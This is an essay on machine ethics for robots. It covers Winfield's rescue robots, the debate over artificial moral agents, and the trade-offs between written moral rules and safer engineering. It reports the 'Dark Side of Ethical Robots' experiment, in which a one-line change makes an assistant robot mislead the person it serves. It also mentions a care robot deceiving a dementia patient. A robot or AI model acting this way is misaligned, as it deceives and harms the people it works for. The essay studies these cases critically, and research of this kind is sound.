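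Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) point out in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that training on human values also raises the question of whose values the data contain. If most of the people who demonstrate how to pass someone in a corridor are young and can hear well, the robot may learn to pass so close that it frightens a resident with a walking frame. Values also change, and a trained robot then needs retraining on new data. A care home could change a written minimum distance in a minute once a resident or nurse noticed the problem.

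A robot can easily measure a distance, but other conditions are harder to detect. The woman in the bathroom could read the rule "Come in if she has fallen" and agree to it in advance. To follow that rule, the robot has to recognise a fall from a thud and a silence behind a closed door, which will probably require training on recordings of other people's falls.

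## The dispute over giving robots moral rules

A robot that could predict a fall might prevent it instead of only detecting it afterwards. Between 2014 and 2018, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built robots that predicted accidents and intervened. They also showed that a programmer could easily make such a robot act against the person it was supposed to help.

### A robot that steps in

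*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes the first experiment. A small robot had to cross an arena without entering a square that represented a hole. A second robot, which stood in for a person, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The first robot used an onboard simulation of itself and its surroundings to predict how each of its possible next actions would affect both robots. If its choice made no difference to the second robot's safety, it took any action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it took the action that was safest for the second robot.

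The second part of this rule let the robot risk a collision, which it normally avoided. It drove into the other robot's path, and the other robot turned away and missed the hole. This worked in every run.

The program's version of the rule differed slightly from Winfield's wording. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), it scored each action by a weighted sum of how close the robot would get to its goal, how close it would get to the "humans", and whether the action would endanger the robot or a "human". To verify the system, researchers later replaced the sum with a logical comparison of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) explain in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*.

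Winfield then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at the same time. The rescuer had no rule for choosing between them, partly because Winfield thinks ethicists, not engineers, should write such rules. In 33 runs, it saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. The robot had time to save one even in those 14 runs, but it sometimes started towards one, detected the other and turned round.

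The robot saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins. A robot that picked one at random and kept going toward it should have saved at least 33. The robot lacked a rule for sticking to a choice, which designers can write without settling a moral question.

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) summarises later tests with humanoid robots, which produced the same dithering in three of five trials. The robot re-evaluated its options about once a second. In some experiments with a single stand-in, the rescuer called out "danger!" first. If the other robot replied that it had understood, the rescuer stopped treating it as unaware and let it continue, which is a simple way of respecting somebody's choice.

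### The same robot, turned against the person

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagine a robot that helps its owner at a street shell game by pointing to the cup with the ball under it. They staged a version with two humanoid robots, one playing the person and the other the assistant, and two positions on the floor, one of which earned a reward. Only the assistant knew which. It predicted the results of five actions: doing nothing, going to either position, or pointing to either one. It then chose the action with the best predicted outcome for the robot playing the person, so it pointed to the right position whenever that robot headed for the wrong one.

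The researchers then changed the assistant's goal. In one version, the goal was its own reward, and it went to the right position itself without regard to the "person". In another, the goal was for the "person" to lose, so the assistant pointed to the wrong position when the "person" was about to choose correctly, and otherwise did nothing. Each change took one line of code and left the code that made the predictions unchanged.

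Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots, but they conclude that engineering alone can't prevent misuse. They consider making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They therefore call for regulation and legislation.

The experiment was small, and the "person" followed every suggestion. It is also a weaker argument against moral rules than it may seem, because the assistant could do harm only by predicting and influencing what somebody would do. A robot with those abilities and no moral rules would be just as easy to misuse. The experiment does show that when a robot's values are written in one short piece of code, anyone with access can change them quickly, for better or worse.

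### Whether robots should be moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine and reject all the reasons researchers give for building artificial moral agents, which they define as robots that reason morally without real-time human input and consider more than safety and security. They want a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills until someone offers better reasons. Formosa and Ryan reply to their arguments point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

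Some researchers consider moral agents inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in a morally charged place without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision.

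Eight researchers responded in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). Winfield agreed that explicit moral agents are not inevitable, but considered a moratorium premature because only a few laboratory prototypes existed. Fabio Fossa objected to the Corti example, arguing that if a company automated the whole emergency line, the machine would take over any moral judgement the operators had exercised, whether or not its designers had thought about that.

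A more substantial reason for giving robots moral rules is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already prevent harm without moral reasoning, for example by putting a sensor in a lift door or a guard on a lawnmower. They argue that if moral machines are merely safe, they should be called safe, because the word "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them.

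Formosa and Ryan think safety is not enough when a robot could prevent harm by stepping in, when it can protect only one of two people, or when safety conflicts with another value. Their example of such a conflict is a patient who refuses medicine. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure the patient always took it, whereas EthEl, a system by Michael and Susan Anderson, weighs the possible harm against the patient's right to refuse. Patients refuse medicine every day, so this is a better example than the crash dilemmas Formosa and Ryan also rely on.

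However, it shows only that somebody must weigh the patient's wishes against the risk. A designer could do this in advance by writing a rule that the robot reminds the patient twice and then tells a nurse. The robot would then follow a moral rule without working out for itself what is right.

Even people who want robots to consider more than safety disagree about whether safety should come first. Adam Poulsen puts it first. In Poulsen's example, the user of an autonomous wheelchair may take over the controls and go faster, but the chair locks the user out if it is about to hit someone. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* allows higher-priority reasons to override some safety constraints. In its example, an agent can save a drowning person only if it risks pushing someone else off a bridge. Putting safety first is easier to test, because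 an inspector can check that the chair always stops without knowing its other values, but it would rule out the rescue.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that moral reasoning would earn a robot public trust. They follow an account on which we rely on machines but do not trust them, because we feel betrayed when a person we trusted lets us down but only disappointed when a machine does. They also find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make people trust them. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability, such as trust that a car will start, from trust based on knowing someone's reasons. People might trust a robot that acted on moral principles more for its reasons but less for its predictability. A care robot might even deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Formosa and Ryan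 conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral agents in general.

Another hope is that a moral robot could refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but her car's built-in breath test stops it from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to tell good uses from bad ones. But the car does no moral reasoning. She is trapped because its designers made "no driving after drinking" a hard constraint. Formosa and Ryan reply that a moral agent could at least consider her situation. It would first have to learn about the violence, though, and would usually have only her word for it, as with the car whose passenger claims a medical emergency.

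According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the idea that machines might reason better than people assumes that we know the right answers. They add that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that a driver acts on instinct in a sudden emergency, whereas a self-driving car may have time to take moral considerations into account. They would leave many slower decisions to people.

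The last reason is that trying to build moral machines teaches us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. Formosa and Ryan cite the Andersons' claim that their software extracted a new principle of medical ethics from experts' judgements. Learning about morality seems a good reason for laboratory research but not for selling robots. Winfield, who regards the work as science, is sceptical about using moral agents in the real world.

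### Who answers for the robot

The two sides are closest on responsibility. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite scholars who want responsibility to stay with people. The Andersons, who build ethical machines, want to blame the designers and builders when a machine behaves unethically, and Vanderelst and Winfield call robots tools.

Formosa and Ryan see a possible gap in responsibility when a robot makes a choice that nobody fully controlled. They think the law can fill it by, for example, making manufacturers or owners liable or requiring users to insure against the risk they impose on others. Dog owners are already held responsible for animals they can't fully control.

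Calling the robot a moral agent could make this harder. In their 2025 review *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues report evidence that people who see harm by an AI as intentional often blame the AI as well as its developers. They warn that companies could use such machines as moral "scapegoats". Of the ten recent papers they reviewed, one advocated building artificial moral agents, two opposed it and seven took no side. A single reviewer chose the papers and left out technical work on building such machines, so the count is weak evidence of opinion across the field.

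Part of the disagreement is about what "moral agent" means. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes moral agents in a substantial sense, which have rights and responsibilities, from agents in the software engineer's sense, which have neither. Formosa and Ryan use the term broadly. They count a car as a simple moral agent if it swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians because that maximises happiness, even though nobody would hold the car responsible.

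The claim that planners should contain moral rules doesn't imply that robots understand morality or can be responsible for what they do. A care robot can follow the rule "stay out of the bathroom unless someone has fallen" without understanding privacy or being responsible for anything. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* similarly claims only that Winfield's robot can consider consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration, without necessarily choosing the right action all things considered. Objections about betrayal, feelings and blame don't count against the bathroom rule, but it still faces the objections that no list of rules covers every case and that people disagree about what the rules should be.

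### No list of rules is complete

Goodall, who gave the earlier example of a car forbidden to brake sharply, also gives a more extreme one. A car that literally obeyed a rule against letting anyone come to harm might never leave the driveway, because entering traffic always carries some risk. A programmer could add exceptions for braking and for ordinary trips, but Goodall calls this a "somewhat futile task", because cars keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs, and because somebody would need absolute moral authority to decide every case.

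A formula always gives an answer, but it doesn't avoid the problem. In another of Goodall's examples, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which would probably end in a worse crash.

Suppose the formula adds 5 points for each person in a severe crash and 2 for each person in a moderate one, and the car has one occupant. Driving off the bridge scores 5. If only the driver is on the bus, hitting it scores 4, so the car hits the bus. If the bus also carries one passenger, hitting it scores 6, so the car drives off the bridge. Squeezing past, with a 90% chance of a severe crash for everyone, scores at least 9. The choice depends on whether the bus has a passenger, whom the car may be unable to see, and on the two point values somebody picked.

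Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, think that adding more rules would not solve the problem, because a consideration that favours an act in one context may count against it in another. If a resident enjoys something, that is usually a reason for a care robot to help her do it. But if she enjoys taunting the man in the next room, her enjoyment counts against helping.

This is different from one reason outweighing another. The Andersons describe a robot that pushes a child to the ground to stop him running in front of a speeding car. Most people would say that the push still counts against the act but that saving the child matters more. A planner can represent that trade-off with priorities or weights, but it can't represent the taunting with a fixed weight on enjoyment, because a fixed weight always counts in the same direction.

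GenEth, a later system by the Andersons that Dennis and Fisher review, deals with part of this. It learns a principle from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. The system scores two options on features such as privacy and safety, then uses the principle to choose between them based on the combination of differences in their scores. For example, it might choose an option that is much worse for privacy because the alternative is slightly worse for safety. The importance of privacy can therefore vary with what else is at stake. But each feature has a fixed duty to increase or reduce it, so a feature for enjoyment would still count in the same direction in every case.

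A defender of rules can reply that the rule about enjoyment was badly written and should have covered only enjoyment that hurts nobody. A particularist would then expect a counterexample to the new rule. Even if the particularist is right about morality, a robot that knows little about its situation, like the one outside the bathroom door, may do better with a rule that is nearly always right.

### How far exceptions, priorities and review can help

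Written exceptions cover the cases someone has foreseen. Priorities among rules can settle a conflict between two rules that nobody had considered together, but the order may be wrong, as it was for Waymo's cars around school buses. Priorities also don't help when no rule mentions a relevant fact.

ETHAN, a system tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft, combines several of these remedies. According to Dennis and Fisher, it relies on tested behaviour in normal conditions and reasons about ethics only in exceptional ones. In exceptional conditions, a planner proposes plans, each labelled with the principles it would violate, and the program chooses between them using a ranking that depends on the context. The researchers used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to verify that the program violates a principle only when all the other available plans are worse.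 This guarantee depends on the ranking and, like the tests for the hospital robot's plans, on the accuracy of the labels.

Human review can catch what the rules miss, but often there isn't time for it. Goodall cites a test-track study in which people in partly automated cars looked away from the road and did things such as reading more often than a control group did. Fossa expects that few people would want a robot that freezes whenever a situation calls for moral judgement. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension.

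### Whose morality the robot follows

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens, cited by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, argues that people will never all agree on the ethical theory to program into a machine, so there is no point in trying. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on a great deal, for instance that killing for fun is wrong, and that medicine and warfare have widely accepted principles. Where people do disagree, they still have to make decisions, and so would a robot. This is a fair answer to Tonkens, but a rule against killing for fun is of little use to a hospital courier robot, which has to decide things like how close it may pass to someone with a walking frame. People may not agree at all on questions like that.

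The Andersons would keep a human in charge where people don't agree on the ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that this can mean giving up the machine's benefits, such as the potential of driverless cars to prevent accidents.

A planner without explicit moral rules still involves moral choices. An engineer who sets a courier robot's passing distance at 30 centimetres has decided how much fright residents should put up with for a faster delivery, even if the engineer thought of it as tuning. Residents are unlikely to object because they don't know anyone made that decision.

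Written rules can hide disagreement too. "Respect residents' dignity" could win a vote in any care home because each voter could read it differently, but the programmer would then have to choose one reading. People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Residents who value privacy and staff who want to avoid complaints may both want the robot to knock before it enters. If they had to rank privacy against efficiency first, they might never agree on a rule about knocking. A concrete rule such as "knock and wait 30 seconds" avoids both the ambiguity and the need to rank values, though it covers fewer situations.

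Another answer is to let each user choose. Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to individual patients' values, and reports a study with 102 participants in which such a robot proved acceptable and usable. Reiter and colleagues note that in almost all existing systems the user can't influence the output. Personal settings suit decisions that mainly affect the user. In an example from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, an elderly woman asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine. Formosa and Ryan think the robot should usually fetch it. But passengers shouldn't be able to choose how much danger their car poses to pedestrians.

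### The case for written rules

People can object to a written rule before anyone gets hurt. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), a separate ethics layer checks each action before the robot carries it out. Inspectors can examine this layer independently of the rest of the controller. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues also favour a separate layer in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. In the developer study described earlier, seven experts met moral requirements more reliably when they stated them separately from the task, which supports the same design.

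Rules also help after something has gone wrong. Dennis and Fisher observe that people may accept a strange route from a satnav without an explanation, but are less likely to accept an unexplained violation of their privacy. With a written rule and a record of the robot's decisions, an investigator can find out whether the robot followed the rule. If it didn't, the engineers have a fault to repair, and if it did, the people who approved the rule have to defend or change it. Without a rule, a company can more easily call the harm an unforeseen effect of training, and the injured person has no particular decision to challenge.

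A robot that follows rules can also treat people consistently, so that a resident who never complains gets as much privacy as one who does. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins caution that moral consistency is good only if we already know the right answers. But a consistent mistake is easier to notice than an occasional one, and a hospital can correct it in every robot at once. The hospital could also spread a bad change just as fast, as the Bristol experiments suggest, so somebody has to record who changed each rule and test the new version before the robots use it.

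These advantages depend on the rule controlling the robot. Winfield's published rule put the "person" first, but the program added up weighted scores. An investigator who read only the rule could have misjudged what the robot would do when the scores were close.

### The case for safer machines and narrower tasks

Better engineering might prevent more harm than better rules. In 14 runs, Winfield's robot let both stand-ins reach the hole because it kept changing direction. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, in a critique that Formosa and Ryan discuss, argue that a more capable robot would have solved this problem, while making it more ethical would not have helped. Some of the robotaxi incidents likewise began with a missed sign or a misread collision. A company with a limited budget may protect more people by spending it on sensors. Formosa and Ryan answer that even a very capable robot will sometimes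 be unable to save everyone, which is true but applies to far fewer cases.

A company can also restrict where a robot works, which Robbins later called "envelopment". Formosa and Ryan give the example of a dishwasher, which can't accidentally hit anyone because it washes dishes inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot at a sink might. For driverless cars, the equivalent would be special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people everywhere else would have to depend on human drivers, who they expect will be more dangerous than driverless cars. They add that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone.

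Their objection is strong for cars but weaker for a hospital courier, which could use a service lift and a corridor closed to visitors, and so would rarely need to ask anyone to move. Somebody would still have to decide whether faster deliveries were worth a longer walk for visitors, but hospital managers could do so openly, with time to consult people.

For the decisions that remain, rules can't easily match human judgement. A nurse may realise that a patient is refusing medicine out of fear and would accept it after a conversation. A robot that correctly applied a rule about respecting refusals would leave. Poulsen, who supports moral agents in care, would not let a surgical robot make ethical decisions, because one that interrupted its main task could injure the patient.

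In the responses that Poulsen and colleagues collected, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas adds that the care robots of the time didn't need moral reasoning. Programmers could derive simple if-then instructions from moral principles, and the robot would only have to recognise the facts. This is an argument against making robots moral agents, but it still allows them to follow moral rules. If the programmers publish their instructions, residents and regulators can inspect and challenge them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also say that if the public has to trust an algorithm, its workings must be transparent and open to scrutiny.

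Researchers are still developing tests for machines that rank moral considerations. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for "hierarchical moral alignment" in agents that make a series of decisions. It can compare agents, but it can't establish whether a hospital would do better to give a courier robot moral rules or to run it in a closed corridor. A hospital could test this by running one robot under each arrangement and counting the injuries, late deliveries and complaints.
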